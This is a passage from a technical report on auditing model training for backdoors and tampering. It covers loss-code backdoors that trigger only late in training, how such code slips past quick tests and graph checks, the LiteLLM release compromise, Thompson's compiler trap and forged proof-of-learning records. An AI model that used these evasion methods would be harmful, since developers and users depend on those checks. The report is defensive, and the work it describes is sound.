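Accidental bugs give some idea of how long a wrong loss can go unnoticed. One of the best-known involves gradient accumulation, a way of training on large batches with limited memory. The code splits the batch into smaller pieces, calculates a gradient for each, adds them up and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

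For a language model, the loss is an average over tokens. If two pieces have total losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ and contain *m*₁ and *m*₂ tokens, the correct loss is

(*L*₁ + *L*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Many libraries instead averaged each piece separately and then took the average of the averages:

½ (*L*₁/*m*₁ + *L*₂/*m*₂)

The two formulas agree when the pieces are equally long. But suppose one piece has 100 tokens and a total loss of 200, and the other has 10 tokens and a total loss of 40. The correct loss is 240/110, or about 2.18. The faulty formula gives 3 because it counts each token in the short piece ten times as much as each token in the long one.

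*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) reports that a researcher first noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, trained on batches of 16 examples, splitting them into different numbers of pieces. The loss should have been the same each time, but it was higher when they used more pieces. The curves matched when they removed the division by the number of tokens, which showed that the division caused the error. They then worked with Hugging Face to correct Transformers.

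The error therefore lasted about three years after someone first noticed it, in public code that many people used, even though comparing a few short runs was enough to expose it. A popular explanation was that rounding errors were building up, and this harmless cause gave people who saw the discrepancy a reason to ignore it. Related mistakes still occur. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, a change to another widely used training library, corrects code that scaled only part of the gradient.

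The Amazon results suggest that such errors are common, at least in newly released models. Of the 61 problems, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message. At least 16 of those occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. In one case the code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model never learned when to stop. In another, rounding prevented 92% of the sampled weights from changing when they should have, while the loss looked normal. *TTrace* (2025) reports that when training is spread over many processors, a faulty run can produce loss and gradient curves much like those of a correct one.

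Comparing individual parts of training with a trusted reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. This is good evidence that value tests catch accidental errors, but weaker evidence that they catch attacks, because an accidental error usually occurs whenever the faulty line runs, while an attacker can choose when altered code takes effect.

### Tests that never reach the altered code

A common test checks a classifier's loss before training. An untrained classifier should give each of *C* categories a probability of about 1/*C*, so its loss should be about −ln(1/*C*), or ln *C*. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that is about 6.9. A loss far from 6.9 suggests a problem with the starting weights or the loss function.

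When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet model from scratch, their code added the backdoor only once the loss fell below 2, to save computing time. At the model's initial loss of about 6.9, the altered code returns the ordinary loss without running the backdoor lines, so it would pass both the ln *C* test and a comparison with an independent calculation. The backdoor lines would not run on a new ten-category model either, because its initial loss of about 2.3 (ln 10) is also above 2.

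In the real run, the loss fell below 2 only after the second scheduled reduction in step size, 60 epochs into the 90. A test that runs for a few seconds on a new model doesn't cover any of the last 30 epochs.

By default, the test in *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) continues until the loss is a tenth of its starting value, or about 0.69 for a model that starts at 6.9. A model can reach that threshold by memorising a small batch. The altered lines would run during the test, but the loss would still fall, and the test checks nothing else.

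The auditor can improve on this by repeating the value and gradient tests on checkpoints from different stages of training, including the end. On a late ImageNet checkpoint, the independently computed loss would be below 2, so the altered code would add the backdoor loss and produce a different figure. This works for a fixed threshold, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe code that starts when the loss has stopped falling quickly, based on the previous steps. A single-step test provides no such history, even with a late checkpoint.

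Broader sets of quick tests have the same limitation. The torchtest2 library runs 18 checks on one batch, typically in about a second. Gwardys introduced 17 kinds of bug into 191 models from families not used to develop the library, and torchtest2 detected 78% of the bugs. An older set of checks detected 40%, and the test of memorising one batch detected 22%. Torchtest2 also found a real mistake in a published image model, whose predictions for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

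It could detect a much smaller share of the bugs that people had reported in practice. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that a test before training could find. The same was true of three of 18 silent training errors from another collection. Many of the rest were in parts of the pipeline that a test of the model alone does not run. Such tests take so few resources that every developer should use them, but passing them is only weak evidence that no one has planted a backdoor.

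### Comparing the computational graph

Since an auditor cannot list every condition under which altered code might act, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking every training step. Their method uses the computational graph, which is PyTorch's record of the operations that lead to the loss for each batch. PyTorch already makes this record so that it can work backwards through the operations to calculate the gradient.

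In ordinary training of an image classifier, the graph runs from the batch through the layers of the network to one loss. The altered code also runs the network on the triggered copies, which adds a second set of operations to the graph. An expert builds the correct graph in advance, checks it and signs it. At every step, the program compares the graph attached to the current loss with the signed one and reports any difference. Counting the loss functions in the graph would not be enough, because the altered code could calculate the second loss without calling a standard loss function.

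The comparison solves the problem with the threshold because the graph is correct while the loss is above 2 and changes at the first step where the backdoor code acts.

Checking only a sample of steps may work if the code acts often. If it acts on 10% of batches, as in the film-review experiment, 50 randomly chosen checks have about a 0.5% chance of missing it. If it acts on 1% of batches, that chance rises to about 61%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov recommend checking every step because a backdoor can be highly effective even when the code acts on only some of them.

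The method assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, and has no access to the optimiser (the code that updates the weights) or the training settings. This excludes much of the inventory. The graph records operations but not the numbers that pass through them, so it would look normal if augmentation code had already rotated and relabelled the photographs. It would also look normal if a runtime add-on multiplied the gradient afterwards. An auditor who uses the graph check still has to examine those components separately.

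The other assumption is that the attacker cannot tamper with the reference graph. A signature protects the stored graph, but the program that makes the comparison needs protection too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that code could evade the check by updating the model without changing the graph, although they knew of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate.

Their prototype worked on ResNet-18, an image classifier that performs the same operations on every batch. Many current language models send each token through only some of their sub-networks, so the graph may differ between batches even in honest training. The auditor might then have to approve a set of graphs or a rule for generating them, which would be harder to check than a single graph.

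*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks how software divides training among thousands of processors. It assumes that a description of the model's calculations is correct and proves that the divided version is equivalent to it. Before an expensive run starts, this can rule out errors introduced by the division. If the original description already contains a backdoor loss, the proof will show only that the divided version calculates the same loss.

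### Time and memory

An ordinary update needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The basic attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each batch it affects, which takes extra time and memory. The difference ought to be obvious to a developer who knows how long a step should take on that machine.

Developers often don't know how much time and memory a normal training run should use. Both depend on the hardware, the training settings and especially the batch size, since larger batches use more memory but shorten the run. A job can also run out of memory for reasons unrelated to an attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that developers can detect an attack from time and memory use only if they have stable baseline measurements for a range of configurations, which many popular frameworks do not provide. An attacker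 can also reduce the extra time and memory by altering fewer batches.

In a long run, the auditor can use earlier steps as a baseline for later ones. If attack code starts running after epoch 60, for example, steps may suddenly take longer even though the batch size and hardware have not changed. Checking the logs for such a jump takes almost no effort. Slow storage or another job on the same machine could also cause a jump, so finding one is a reason to test the code on checkpoints from before and after it. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that there is no attack code, because the code may have been active from the beginning.

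### Checking rules during training

The auditor can also use software to check that certain rules hold throughout the training run. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 silent training errors with known causes. About a third were in the developers' own code and another third were in training frameworks. The rest were in mathematical libraries, hardware, compilers and elsewhere.

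One of these errors affected BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. Some layers were small enough for each processor to keep a full copy, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of the gradient on only one processor, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed another nine days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

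A rule that the copies must be identical after every update would have exposed the bug almost immediately. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that finds such rules automatically. It records well-written example programs as they train, identifies which relationships always hold and under what conditions, and checks new runs for violations. They reproduced 20 real errors, and the tool detected 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025).

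These were accidental errors, and a backdoor can work without breaking any of the rules. The altered loss code produces a valid loss and a valid gradient, and the processors can all apply the same update. An auditor could add rules to catch tampering, such as requiring that the network run exactly once per batch or that the loss equal an independent calculation from the same outputs.

A monitor for training code usually runs inside the program it monitors. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify a Python program's integrity from within, because a compromised package could overwrite both the function that performs the check and the hash it compares against. Such a package could also overwrite software that compares graphs or records batches. A separate process could inspect the program's memory, but they think this would be too complicated in practice. An auditor who relies on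 a monitor inside the training program therefore has to trust every package the program imports, which may be about 300 packages if it uses Transformers.

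## Securing and checking the training environment

A reviewer can approve every line of the training code without knowing which program ran. Build services compile the libraries, package indexes distribute them, installers copy them into containers, and employees start the jobs. An attacker at any of these points can alter what the machine runs without changing the reviewed source.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard list of software supply-chain threats to machine learning. In its comparison, the training code corresponds to source code, the training run to the build, the finished model to the released package, and the training data to a dependency. The table pairs each threat with the controls that address it most directly.

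| Threat to a model | Most direct control |
|---|---|
| Someone submits an unauthorised change to the training code | Two-person approval |
| An attacker takes over the code repository | Access control |
| The developer trains from modified source | Reproducible builds; build provenance |
| The developer uses a compromised library, dataset or starting model | Pinned hashes; a dataset audit for the data |
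| An attacker compromises the training process | Isolation; hardware attestation |
| Someone uploads a modified model | Model signing |
| An attacker takes over the site that hosts the model | Model signing |
| A user downloads an impostor's model | Model signing, if the user knows which publisher to expect |

A dataset audit covers part of one row in the table. The other controls also have weaknesses, and a recent attack on an AI software company got past several of them at once.

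### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets programs call many AI models. According to LiteLLM, the company's release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. This attack was separate from the one in March.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at the company committed a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents to a public repository. Colleagues soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

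On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token gave control of every repository and did not trigger GitHub's usual second login check for sensitive actions. The attacker then added automated jobs to internal repositories to collect their stored secrets, including two engineers' tokens. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, an analysis by the security company Socket, Zanki (2026) independently dates such jobs to 11 days before the release.

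The attacker next tried to make the release software fetch the package from a malicious repository. That software's repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker could not get the change approved. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and pushed the change. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other engineer's.

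The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the package on PyPI at 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. According to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), there were about 49,000 downloads, and the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

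LiteLLM is not a training library, but malware in a compromised release could have reached training jobs. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware ran every time Python started. A training job that shared a Python installation with LiteLLM would have run it without importing the package. The PyTorch Lightning malware, by contrast, ran only after an import. The LiteLLM malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely, but code running inside a training process could also replace a loss function in memory.

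A reviewer who read LiteLLM's official source that morning would probably have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code came from another repository.

### Pinned and hashed dependencies

If a developer pins every package to an exact version and hash, the installer rejects any file that does not match. A match proves that the file is the one recorded earlier, but not that it was safe when its hash was recorded.

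In October, pinning protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version, since LiteLLM reports that all previous releases are safe. But a developer who updated during the 103 minutes before PyPI froze the package, and recorded the new hash, would have pinned the malware. The installer would then have accepted the malicious file from a local cache on every install.

The malicious versions in March were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026), so a developer who installed only releases at least a week old would have avoided both attacks. But waiting also delays security fixes by a week, unless someone reviews urgent ones separately.

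An auditor should check that the pins cover the container image as well as the Python packages. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that quotes the company, explains that the March attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image because that image pinned its dependencies. In October the attacker also published malicious images, so pinning dependencies did not protect anyone who downloaded one of them.

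### Isolated and reproducible builds

An isolated build runs on a fresh machine without network access. If the isolation works, only the inputs that the developer declared can enter the result. A training job can run in a similar way, with its packages already installed and no internet access, so that malicious code cannot download more software or send out stolen keys. Isolation does not keep out malicious code that is among the declared inputs.

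A build is reproducible if the same source and build environment always produce the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the package and compare its hash with that of the published file. If LiteLLM's builds had been reproducible, anyone who rebuilt version 1.107.0 from the official source would have got a different file from the published one, and could have detected the substitution without relying on LiteLLM's accounts, keys or servers.

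The attacker could have defeated the rebuild check by using the owner's token to put the malicious code in the official source. The rebuilt file would then have matched the published one, but anyone who read the source changes could have seen the malicious code. Rebuilding and code review therefore work best together. An auditor who cannot rebuild every package should start with those that load data, compute the loss or update the weights.

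### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Few users rebuild the software they install, so most rely on the build service's statement of how it made each file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for these statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), each statement contains the identity of the build service, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the hashes of the dependencies.

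The current SLSA specification has three levels for builds:

| Build level | Requirement | What an attacker must do to forge the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance statement exists | Write a false one |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs it | Interfere with the build service, or steal its signing key |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Find a serious weakness in the build service itself |

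Older documents use a different SLSA scale. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the 2021 scheme, which had four levels and required isolated builds and two-person review at the highest level. An auditor who reads that a supplier has reached "SLSA level 3" should ask which version the supplier means.

Even a genuine level 3 statement might not have stopped the October release, because the official pipeline built the package and the attacker did not need to forge anything. An automatic comparison with the expected repository would have flagged the release if the statement listed the malicious repository as an input, but not if it listed only the repository that held the release software. SLSA asks build services to make a best effort to list all dependencies, so an auditor cannot assume that the list is complete.

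A provenance statement for a model could contain the hashes of the training code, container, dataset and final weights, but an auditor can check it much less thoroughly than a statement about ordinary software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that two honest runs of the same training procedure usually produce different weights, so getting a different hash after rebuilding the model does not prove tampering. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with valid provenance. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and similar frameworks shift trust to whoever signs the statement rather than removing the need for it.

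One suggestion is to limit how much of the pipeline an auditor must take on trust. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantising the weights can all give identical results when repeated, so an auditor can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then depends on a signed statement. Comparing hashes would expose tampering in a conversion script, for example, but not in the loss computation, which is part of training.

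### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Versions for AI also list datasets and models. One such format is part of CycloneDX, now an international standard (ECMA-424), according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

These lists are most useful after an incident. A company with an accurate list for every training job could have searched for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and found within minutes which jobs to investigate. Before anyone knew about the attack, the same lists would have shown the malicious package under its correct name and version, with no sign of a problem.

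Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, including software for training, data storage and serving models. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, which would take one person 196 years to read at 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year. The dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. The true ratio is higher because the count left out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

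Few companies use all 48 projects to train one model, but there are enough of them that an auditor should not accept a handwritten list. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a container image may combine several older images with packages from different sources, so no single file lists everything inside it. The auditor should generate a list from the container that ran and investigate anything missing from the developer's bill of materials. The auditor also needs hashes, because an attacker can alter a file without changing its version number.

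### Access control and two-person approval

Two-person approval is meant to stop one dishonest or careless employee from changing the training code alone. The software that enforces it checks only for two accounts, and in October a single attacker held both accounts.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve any release an engineer started. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to release a version. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the stricter rule with the owner's token anyway. They think the attacker used two engineers' tokens instead to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs.

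Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is 0.01%. If a single break-in would expose both, the chance is close to 1%, and the second approval adds almost no protection. LiteLLM's tokens were exposed in this way, because one uncancelled key led to all three.

The auditor should find out who can edit the code, start a job, replace the container, and switch off the rules that govern these actions. The last group matters most and is easy to forget. Administrator accounts should require a physical device for sensitive changes, and automated systems should have tokens limited to the few actions they perform. The attacker took the owner's token from a platform for proposing code changes, a task that does not require control of a whole organisation.

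The auditor should also check the logs for times when someone bypassed or relaxed a rule. LiteLLM's strict approvals stopped the attacker's first attempt, and the bypass that followed was more conspicuous. An alert to someone whose account was not compromised might have exposed the attack before the release.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a new release pipeline, introduced after the March attack, with isolated environments and stronger security gates. The October attacker bypassed these defences by taking over the accounts that controlled them. A list of installed controls is therefore weak evidence of security unless the auditor also knows who can change them.

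### Signed models

A digital signature lets a user check that a file has not changed since someone with a particular key signed it. Developers who sign with long-lived keys have to store them safely for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using temporary keys. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the file, and can then discard the key. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

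Their software hashes every file in a model's directory, which takes nearly all the time, and then signs the result. On their fastest machine, signing an 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 seconds, and signing the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took about 32 minutes. Signing time is therefore not a good reason to leave a model unsigned.

A user who checks the signature and the log knows that the model is the same version everyone else received. A publisher who watches the log can also spot signatures the company did not intend to make. These checks protect against someone replacing the model on a hosting site. But Meiklejohn and colleagues state that a signature gives no information about what a model does or how its publisher produced it. If altered loss code planted a backdoor during training, the publisher will unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

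An auditor can conclude from a valid signature only that someone was able to use the signer's key or account. The signature on LiteLLM's October release correctly showed that the official pipeline had built it, but not that anyone at LiteLLM wanted to release it. The case suggests that the usual lesson, that a signature shows who built something and not what it does, slightly overstates what a signature proves.

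Afterwards the company replaced its signing key, and from 15 November it used signatures that don't require a stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows that users can now check that a container image came from the official release workflow on the main branch of a particular repository. This makes it harder to pass off an image built elsewhere as official. But the October attacker changed the release software and then ran the official workflow. An attacker who did the same on the main branch would produce an image that passes the new check.

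The Open Source Security Foundation has published a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing, in which the signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures on download is still a manual step, and the signatures offer no protection if nobody does it.

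Which files the publisher signed also matters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters templates and other small files accompanying a model. Publishers often sign only the weights, so the signature remains valid after the change. Signing all of the model's files, and checking the signature when the model runs, prevents this attack.

### Checkpoints that run code when loaded

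A valid signature can also cover a file that attacks the machine opening it. PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call ordinary Python functions. Loading a malicious checkpoint can therefore run an attacker's code before the program uses any weights. If this happens at the start of fine-tuning, the code can alter the loss function, just as a malicious package can.

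PyTorch offers a restricted loading mode that is meant to accept only weights and a few other harmless kinds of object. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in this mode, in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default. Keras, another machine-learning framework, had a similar flaw in its safe mode, which its maintainers disclosed the same year. An auditor who finds that a developer used safe loading should therefore also check which version of the library the developer used.

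Storing the weights in a format such as safetensors, which holds numbers and a short description of their layout, removes this risk but does not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves. Old files still need to be converted, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite attacks on services that do this. They add that antivirus software often fails to recognise malicious models. The safest course is to convert the files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, then copy only the converted files to the training cluster.

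### Hardware attestation

Most of the controls so far concern files before they run. Hardware attestation provides evidence about what a machine loaded. The machine has a security chip with a register, *r*, that software can extend but not overwrite. Before each component *m* starts, the component before it computes a hash and adds it to the register:

*r* ← *H*(*r* ‖ *H*(*m*))

*H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so malware that starts later cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with *r*, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. If the signed value of *r* equals the one the auditor calculated from reviewed software, the machine loaded that software.

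Some processors and graphics chips can run programs in a trusted execution environment, which prevents even the machine's administrators from reading or changing the program's memory. This could have made the sabotage alleged at ByteDance considerably harder, because logging in to a machine would not have been enough to alter a running job.

The measurement covers only what the machine hashes. If it hashes the container image but the job installs a Python package after starting, the package does not affect *r*. If the developer built the image with LiteLLM 1.107.0 inside and then declared it the expected image, the attestation would be valid and the malware would run. The measurement also does not show that a program stayed intact after loading, since a malicious package could still alter other code in the same process.

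The attestation also does not cover a particular set of weights unless the measured program hashes them and includes the hash in a signed report. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments in a similar way to record which data went into training, but leave this as future work. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation promising but say that it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. Where it does exist, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and should ask who had physical access to the machines, because a skilled attacker with enough time at a machine may be able to extract its signing key.

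### Thompson's compiler

Someone still has to build the software whose hash the auditor expects. Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compromised compiler can defeat source review completely.

Thompson's example has two steps. In the first, the attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks Unix passwords. The alteration is visible in the compiler's source code, but not in the password program's.

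The second step hides it. Like many compilers, this one is written in the language it compiles, so an existing copy must compile its source. The attacker adds another rule that makes the compiler insert both rules into the result when it recognises its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source. From then on, the clean source produces a compromised compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

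A compiler in a training environment could recognise the function that computes the loss and add the hidden second loss that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described. The dataset, the training code, the framework's source and the compiler's source would all be clean. Reproducible builds would not reveal the change if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because every build would produce the same compromised file.

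### Wheeler's reply and how far it carries over

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, published a practical answer in 2005 called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to test the first. He developed the method further in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Call the suspect compiler *A* and its source code *c*, and write *A*(*c*) for the program that *A* produces from that source. The auditor takes an unrelated compiler, *T*, and compiles the source twice:

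*B*₁ = *T*(*c*)

*B*₂ = *B*₁(*c*)

The auditor then compares *B*₂ with *A*(*c*). The first result, *B*₁, will differ from *A* because different compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if both translations are correct, *B*₁ and *A* behave the same way, so they must produce identical files when they compile *c*. If *A* contains Thompson's trap, *A*(*c*) will contain it too but *B*₂ will not, so the comparison will fail.

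*T* can be slow or old, as long as it translates *c* correctly and doesn't contain a trap that affects this source. To evade the check, an attacker would need to have compromised both compilers in compatible ways, which is harder if they come from different organisations or decades. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a large C compiler, and on a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, where it detected the corruption. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

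An auditor can apply this method to the compilers that build a training framework, as long as their source code is available and they produce the same output every time they compile the same code. The auditor can then use the checked compiler to rebuild the framework. The method can't be used on much of the software that chip makers supply for their processors, because it comes without source code.

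Rounding makes a training run harder to check than a compilation. An auditor could build the training program with the trusted compiler, run it on the same data with the same random numbers, and compare the weights. This would work with exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding differences between programs built by two uncompromised compilers can grow over thousands of updates, so a mismatch in the final weights would not be evidence of tampering.

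Comparing the gradients from a single update, as Wen and colleagues do, avoids most of this growth. It would probably detect a trap that acts on every batch but could easily miss one that acts rarely or makes very small changes. The whole run therefore needs separate checks.

Wheeler's reply is least useful when one model helps to make another. A developer may use an existing model to label data, write training code or score a new model's answers. If the existing model has a backdoor, it could pass the backdoor on, much as Thompson's compiler did, and there is no source code from which to rebuild a clean copy. The auditor can give the same work to a model from another developer, but two models will often label or score the same example differently even if neither has a backdoor. Wheeler needed only to compare two files, but here someone has to judge which differences look deliberate.

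## Checking that the declared training run produced the model

Even after reviewing the code and checking the machines, an auditor has only the developer's word that this code, run on this dataset, produced the released weights. Someone could have added undeclared data, run a different version of the code, or edited the weights afterwards. To rule this out, the auditor needs the data in training order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during the run. The obvious test is to retrain the model and check whether the weights match.

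Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every model's run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The result would also be hard to interpret, because two runs that both follow the declared procedure usually produce different weights.

### Why honest runs differ

Because of rounding, the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. A graphics processor splits a large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA processor, using the same software version and random seed and the framework's deterministic settings. The trained weights were identical across repeated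 runs on one type of processor but differed between types.

The order of addition is only one cause. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's graphics processors also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different hardware.

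These differences grow because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces a very different final model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured the growth on a small image classifier, ResNet-20. They repeated a CIFAR-10 run with the same starting weights and batches, then divided the distance between the two sets of weights by the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated one step at a time from the saved weights, the ratio was about 0.001. When they repeated all 200 epochs, it was 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. Deterministic settings reduced this to 0.569 but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage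 point.

An auditor who re-runs an ordinary training job and compares only the final weights will learn almost nothing. Re-running short stretches of training between checkpoints and comparing the results is much more informative.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues built their method, proof-of-learning, on this observation. They wanted to let developers prove ownership of a stolen model, but an auditor can use the same records. The developer saves the weights every *k* steps, together with a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The auditor loads one checkpoint, *W*ₜ, trains for *k* steps and compares the result, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, with the developer's next checkpoint:

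‖*W*′ₜ₊ₖ − *W*ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ *δ*

The tolerance, *δ*, allows for rounding differences that occur even when the developer is honest. The auditor also checks the first checkpoint. If the developer says the starting weights were random, a statistical test can show whether they fit the declared distribution. If the developer downloaded the starting weights, those weights need a separate proof.

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the method worked with one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers already save. To reduce computing time, the researchers proposed that the auditor re-run only the few largest updates in each epoch, because they expected a forged record to contain unusually large jumps.

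Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described how to forge a record by crafting training examples to fit it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack worked only if the auditor checked widely spaced checkpoints with a loose tolerance. It also introduced two attacks that were more reliable and needed less computation.

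In the first, the forger draws a straight line from some random starting weights to the finished weights and uses closely spaced points along it as fake checkpoints. The forger declares a step size of almost zero, so when the auditor re-runs an interval, the weights barely move. The next fake checkpoint is also very close, so the difference falls within the tolerance. This works even if the auditor re-runs every interval. The forger does no training, and the declared data can be anything, so a developer could attach a clean dataset to a model trained on something else.

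The second attack exploits the rule about large updates. If the auditor checks the five largest updates per epoch, the forger performs five large, genuine updates and fakes the rest. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the auditor always selected the genuine ones.

A tolerance that shrinks as the update gets smaller stops both of these attacks and the earlier one. But nobody knows how to set a tolerance that provably accepts rounding differences from honest training and rejects everything else. Fang and colleagues conclude that this would require a better theory of how neural networks train.

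A tolerance that stops wholesale forgery may still let an attacker insert a backdoor. In these experiments, *δ* was 0.008 times the distance between two independently trained models. An attacker who could shift the weights by that much in the same direction in every interval would cover the full distance in 125 intervals. Ordinary training between the shifts would probably undo some of this, but a backdoor may need a much smaller change. Microsoft's researchers planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons.

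### How many intervals to re-run

The auditor can avoid the second attack by choosing intervals at random, after the developer has handed over hashes of all the checkpoints. The number to re-run depends on how many intervals the attacker had to tamper with. If *t* of 1,000 intervals are bad and the auditor re-runs *n* of them, the chance of missing every bad one is

C(1000 − *t*, *n*) / C(1000, *n*)

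where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 100 bad intervals, re-running 30 finds at least one about 96% of the time, for 3% of the cost of the original training. With 10 bad intervals, the same 30 re-runs succeed only about 26% of the time. The auditor would need about 260 to reach 95%, which is roughly a quarter of the original cost. With a single bad interval, it takes 950.

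The published attacks fall at both ends of this range. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ImageNet backdoor was active for the last 30 of 90 epochs, or about 333 of 1,000 intervals. Re-running eight intervals chosen at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The attack on the AugMix augmentation needed only ten manipulated batches, which could all fall within one interval.

The calculation also assumes that re-running a bad interval always exposes it. If there are 100 bad intervals and the tolerance hides half of them, 30 re-runs find at least one about 79% of the time instead of 96%.

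Random sampling is therefore likely to catch tampering that lasted for much of the run but likely to miss a brief intervention. The auditor can improve the chance of detection by always re-running the last interval, to check that it produces the released weights, and any interval in which the logs show a crash or an unexplained change.

### Training transcripts

Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper tests that the auditor could apply to every interval. They use the fact that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

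*M*(*d*, *W*) = *L*ᵥ(*W*) − *L*(*d*, *W*)

where *L*ᵥ is the average loss on text kept out of training and *L*(*d*, *W*) is the loss on the passage. If the average is 3.2 and the passage scores 3.0, memorisation is 0.2. The average across a batch of training passages peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them, then fades. Fake checkpoints on a straight line do not show this pattern, because no training took place between them.

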